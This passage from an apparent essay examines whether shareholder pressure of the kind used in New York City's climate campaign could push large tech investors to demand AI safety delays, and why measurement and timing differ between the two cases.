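But the 37% doesn't measure what the campaign achieved. Suppose a fund has half its money in a power company with an emissions score of 100 and half in a software company with a score of 10. The average is 55. If the software company's shares rise until it makes up 70% of the portfolio, the average falls to 37, a drop of about a third, although neither company has cut its emissions. Technology shares rose a great deal between 2019 and 2024, and power stations would have become cleaner in those years even without New York's letters. To isolate the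 campaign's effect, somebody would have to compare companies the funds pressed with similar ones they left alone.

Levine could use the same method, though its results are uncertain. He could ask the city's managers how they intend to vote on AI risk at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and recommend replacing those who have no answer. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so they could offer to let it postpone payments during a safety delay. At Amazon, at least, no founder has enough votes to block shareholders who ask for this.

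The comparison with climate campaigns fails in other ways. Investors can track a company's carbon emissions in tonnes from year to year, but nobody has an equivalent measure for the chance that a lab causes a catastrophe. Climate campaigners can also spread their effort over thousands of companies, most of which have no controlling founder, whereas only a few labs build the most capable AI models.

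Timing may be the biggest difference between shareholder campaigns on climate and on AI. The city's funds aim to cut their portfolios' emissions to zero by 2040, so a company that misses a target in 2030 still has ten years to catch up. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of AI agents covered only the next six to twelve months, a period in which most listed companies hold one annual meeting.
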